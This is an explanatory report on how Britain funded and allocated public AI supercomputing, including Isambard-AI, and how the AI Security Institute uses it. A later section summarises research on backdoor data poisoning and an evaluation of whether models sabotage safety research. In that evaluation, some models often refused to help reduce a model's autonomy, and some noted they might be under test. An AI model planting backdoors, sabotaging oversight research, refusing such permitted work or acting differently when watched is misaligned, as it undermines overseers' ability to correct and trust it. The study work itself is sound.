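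In April 2023, Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan announced a taskforce on foundation models with its own budget of £100 million. Its job was to work on AI safety, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British AI capabilities. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was building a research team inside government to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

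Hogarth's researchers began work without waiting for a supercomputer. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised Sunak to give the taskforce deep access to their models. The Prime Minister's data science unit was helping with compute to fine-tune models and study their internals, according to passages of the taskforce's report in the forum post *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce*.

Meanwhile the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was looking for a site for the UK AI Research Resource. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, gives the builders' account. In early July 2023 officials asked supercomputing centres which of them could house a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol was already building a smaller supercomputer at a car park on the edge of the city, where up to five megawatts of power was available. It proposed a machine with 3,000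 GPUs, the panel's minimum. DSIT then asked for the largest machine that the power supply would allow, and the manufacturers fitted in 5,448 accelerators, each combining an H100 GPU with an ordinary processor. The available electricity therefore determined the machine's size, rather than an estimate of what researchers or testers needed.

The terms of the grant give priority to safety research. UKRI's grant letter, part of which the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing has published, funds support to enable "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". It also covers research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies, including the taskforce. The underlying funding agreement dates from 23 October 2023, nine days before the government opened its AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park. Congress had included no comparable emphasis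 on safety in its definition of the NAIRR.

On the first day of the summit, Donelan announced that the government had tripled the resource's funding to £300 million, of which £225 million was for Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine. The rest of the resource was Dawn, a Cambridge supercomputer with more than 1,000 Intel accelerators, which was intended for research on fusion energy, health care and climate modelling. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the UK government promised researchers that they could use the machines to test the safety of advanced models and to look for new drugs and clean energy. The taskforce would have "priority access". McIntosh-Smith and colleagues attribute the priority for safety research to the government's announcement of their machine shortly before the summit.

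### The institute's place in the queue

At the summit the government turned the taskforce's research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing what it learned with governments, companies and the public. The institute would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Its staff worked inside the ministry responsible for AI policy, so its findings had readers in government. The NAIRR Task Force had not arranged this for critical research.

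DSIT expected both the testing and the research to need compute, and it repeated the promise of priority access to the UK AI Research Resource. It did not define priority, which could have meant a fixed number of accelerators or a place at the front of the queue. DSIT acknowledged that the institute's work would also depend on access to companies' models, but it could only say that it would ask companies to extend to the institute what they had pledged to the taskforce.

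In April 2024, two members of the Bristol team described the arrangements for sharing the machine (Williams and Alam, 2024, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*). Their slides listed the institute alongside the public funders, the university and the centre that owns the site, but gave no percentages. They also summarised DSIT's draft principles for access, which named "AI safety and understanding", applied foundation models and large-scale AI as fields of research to support. A year later, DSIT allocated most of the time and the university had 5% (Williams, 2025, *The Isambards*). The institute's share presumably came out of DSIT's, since the institute belongs to the department.

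The institute had priority access to the public machines, but little capacity was available during its first 20 months. The government had promised working machines by summer 2024. In July of that year, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn offered early users about 400 of its accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer (Narayan, 2026). A first phase of Isambard-AI with 168 accelerators opened soon afterwards, and the full machine opened in July 2025. The first phase could run models with published weights, because four of its accelerators could hold a model the size of GPT-3, but it had fewer than half as many accelerators as the French team used to train BLOOM.

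### Cancellation and revival

The government had chosen Edinburgh for the exascale machine in October 2023. MLex's *AI safety research a focus of planned UK supercomputer* reported that DSIT listed AI safety research among the machine's tasks. That November, Hunt promised another £500 million for AI compute. Labour won the general election of July 2024, and on 2 August the new government dropped both commitments, £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for the UK AI Research Resource. DSIT blamed the previous government for promising money it had not budgeted for.

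The £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn survived, and so did the institute. Ghahramani's panel had warned against carrying out only parts of its plan, but for the next ten months Britain was building the UK AI Research Resource without the larger general machine meant to accompany it. The cuts mainly hurt scientists who run simulations, but they also removed the money for expanding AI compute, which might later have benefited the testers.

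Ministers began to reverse course in January 2025, when they published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford and committed to expanding the UK AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Clifford wanted Britain to have leading companies in important parts of the AI industry, partly so that it would have influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. The panel had made a similar claim about steering frontier AI. In both documents, the influence was to come from building AI rather than from testing other people's.

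In June 2025 the government committed up to £750 million to a new Edinburgh supercomputer, which it expects to open in 2027. The machine will replace ARCHER2 and serve both simulation and AI. The following month DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out the whole programme, worth up to £2 billion by 2030.

| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Exascale machine and UK AI Research Resource | About £900 million, with £100 million for the resource |
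| April 2023 | Taskforce on foundation models | £100 million |
| November 2023 | First phase of the UK AI Research Resource | £300 million |
| August 2024 | Exascale machine and further AI compute cancelled | £800 million and £500 million |
| June 2025 | New Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million |
| July 2025 | Twentyfold expansion of the UK AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion |
| June 2026 | New national AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million |

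DSIT plans to expand capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", a measure of low-precision calculations per second. The builders of Isambard-AI say that machine alone provides 21, so the target equals 20 Isambard-AIs, or about 109,000 accelerators. That is more than Anthropic's 2021 ideal for the NAIRR, and each chip would be several times as fast as those Anthropic had in mind, but the leading companies already had more than 109,000 by 2025.

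Cambridge launched Zenith, the successor to Dawn, in June 2026 after a £36 million upgrade that made the system about six times as powerful, according to Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*. In April 2026, Isambard-AI still had the 5,448 accelerators it launched with.

In the evidence it published with the roadmap, DSIT (2025) argued that the market provides too little compute for researchers, start-ups and small firms. UKRI's AI cluster had been oversubscribed by 350% in a year, and an H100 could cost up to £36,000. DSIT also cited the danger of relying on foreign infrastructure for defence, health care and public services, but its economic case for the spending hardly concerns oversight.

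The roadmap nevertheless gave the testers a firmer promise than the one from 2023. DSIT undertook to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for the AI Security Institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund that backs British AI companies. The institute would use its capacity to evaluate and red-team foundation models and to analyse frontier risks, and it would decide for itself how to divide the time. This is the clearest official statement in either country that public compute exists partly for scrutinising AI models. DSIT did not specify how many accelerators or hours it would provide.

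### What the testers ran, and where

There seems to be no published figure for how many hours the institute has used on Isambard-AI, or for how much of its testing runs on commercial clouds. The known projects give some idea of how it divides its work.

Two of its studies on Isambard-AI involved training models from scratch. The first was about data poisoning, in which someone plants documents online so that a model trained on them will misbehave. The documents might, for example, create a backdoor, a phrase that makes the model do something its developer has forbidden. The institute worked on the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls it the largest study of the problem so far. Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said on the centre's podcast *Node to Node* in mid-2026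 that a few hundred documents were enough to poison a model. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to change much more of the data.

The other study tested whether descriptions of AI in a model's training text shape its character. Emma Hindley, the DSIT official responsible for public compute, said in the same podcast that models trained on text about AI behaving like the Terminator tended to be less cooperative, while those trained on text about helpful AI tended to be more cooperative.

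Both experiments needed compute to train models, because the researchers had to control the training data. The results show in general how large models go wrong, but not whether a particular company's model contains a backdoor.

To test a company's model, the institute needs access to that model, and a supercomputer matters much less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, of whether four models would sabotage safety research if a company used them as research assistants. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three from Anthropic, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

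The researchers built a simulated workplace in which another AI model played the human users and generated the results of the assistant's actions. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the assistant was working on its own replacement, and whether a human was involved. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the early Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. When answering without extended reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned in 12.7% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

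The companies supplied nearly all the AI in this experiment and determined how much the testers could see. The institute did not hold the weights of the models it was testing, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation. Anthropic let the testers read its models' full reasoning, but they did not have GPT-5's. Isambard-AI has enough memory for more than 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model, but it could not have replaced the missing weights or reasoning.

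The institute could therefore test companies' models before the machine was ready. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full Isambard-AI opened eight months later.

Testing of this kind depends on the companies' goodwill. As of early 2026, no British law required them to give the institute access, and when a company declines to share a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Foreign governments can also cut off access. Hazell reported that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers after a US export order barred any foreign national from using them. On its face, such an order would also apply to British officials. Hazell concluded that Britain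 needs its own models and machines, which would protect British users but would not help anyone examine an American model.

### Who else gets time

Isambard-AI had up to 4,000 users on about 1,000 projects by mid-2026. McIntosh-Smith said it was always full and that every call for projects attracted far more applications than it could accept. He thought health was the largest field. One company was building models to predict Alzheimer's disease, and a Bristol team was training cameras to spot sick cows. University College London had used the machine for language models that handle Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and English case law.

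Most applicants go through open competitions. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the route for small firms, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the one for beginners. UKRI ran larger competitions for scientific projects, including two titled *AIRR compute opportunity*. Companies in the Sovereign AI Unit's portfolio have their own allowance, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

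| Route | Who or what it is for | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users, and trials of code and methods | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small firms developing AI products | Up to 20,000 |
| AI for Science | Large projects in priority sciences | 200,000 to 1,000,000 |
| AI open access | Similar sciences, with a wider range of sizes | 50,000 to 1,400,000 |
| Sovereign AI | Companies that the government's fund supports | Up to 1,000,000 |
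| AI Security Institute | Its own evaluation and research | Not published |

These are generous amounts of computing time for scrutinising models. A small firm's 20,000 hours would just cover the open-model part of Stanford's 2022 evaluation. The largest grant exceeds what the BLOOM team used, and Isambard-AI's accelerators do the arithmetic of training roughly three times as fast as that team's did. An academic team could now build a model of GPT-3's size on one award, which neither panel's plans had guaranteed. Repeating GPT-4's training run would take the whole machine four to five months, during which the other 1,000 projects would have to stop.

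Outside the institute, however, safety has become less prominent in the published priorities. An early call, UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, gave AI safety as an example of suitable basic research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025) instead listed fundamental AI research, especially on robots and other AI with a physical body, and work on biology, materials and defence. The two larger science calls listed fusion, medicine, materials, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven discovery. A safety researcher could still apply under a broad heading such as fundamental AI research, but would have to compete with projects that matched the priorities more closely.

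The UK government has also extended its promise of priority beyond the taskforce, which held it in 2023. When the full machine opened, the government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* promised priority to projects that would help economic growth and the health service. Start-ups have gained most since then. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that the Sovereign AI fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The fund doubled the start-ups' compute, and because the machine is already full, any extra hours for them must come from other users.

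Nobody has published the share of time that goes to safety or evaluation. In April 2025, when the first phase had about 500 users, Alam (2025), in *Status of UK AI Supercomputing*, highlighted five projects, three of which examined how AI systems behave: the poisoning research, a study of whether diagnostic systems are biased by skin colour, and work at the Turing Institute on training runs that others can reproduce exactly. Alam chose them as success stories, so they are weak evidence about the other hundred or so. Hindley gave two reasons for building Isambard-AI, faster science and the growth that follows from it, and said of the open calls: "This is not about advancing specific areas, this is about advancing science."

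### The review and the decision to test

The review arguably helped make state testing possible. The panel recommended the UK AI Research Resource, Hunt funded it, Bristol offered the number of GPUs the panel had specified, and the institute now trains models on the resulting machine. The testers could hardly have afforded to build such a machine themselves, since 5,448 H100s at £36,000 each would cost about £196 million, nearly twice the taskforce's first budget. The panel had also worried that dependence on industrial partners for compute could affect oversight.

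But the panel did not propose a state testing body, and it did not recommend structured access to companies' models. Sunak's government later supplied both, through the taskforce and the companies' pledges. The government seems to have first publicly linked Isambard-AI to the testers in September 2023, when Donelan said in a government announcement that the machine would help with the taskforce's "mission-critical work". That was six months after the review and seven weeks before the summit.

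The events of 2024 also suggest that state testing was a separate decision from public compute. The new government cancelled £1.3 billion of planned compute but kept the institute, whose staff went on testing companies' models while Isambard-AI was still being built. If testing had depended on the panel's machines, the delay should have stopped it. The review did contribute to the institute's other work, its experiments on models that it trains itself. Without the review, those experiments would have been smaller or would have had to run on rented hardware.

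Isambard-AI may have gained more from the Bletchley summit than it has contributed to AI testing. Bristol had offered 3,000 GPUs before DSIT asked for as many as the site could power, and the budget tripled on the day the delegates arrived. Ministers might have found the money anyway, since they also wanted Britain to compete in AI. Either way, the biologists and start-ups whose work now fills Isambard-AI got a much larger computer than the panel had asked for, at a time when the government wanted to show that it took the dangers of AI seriously.
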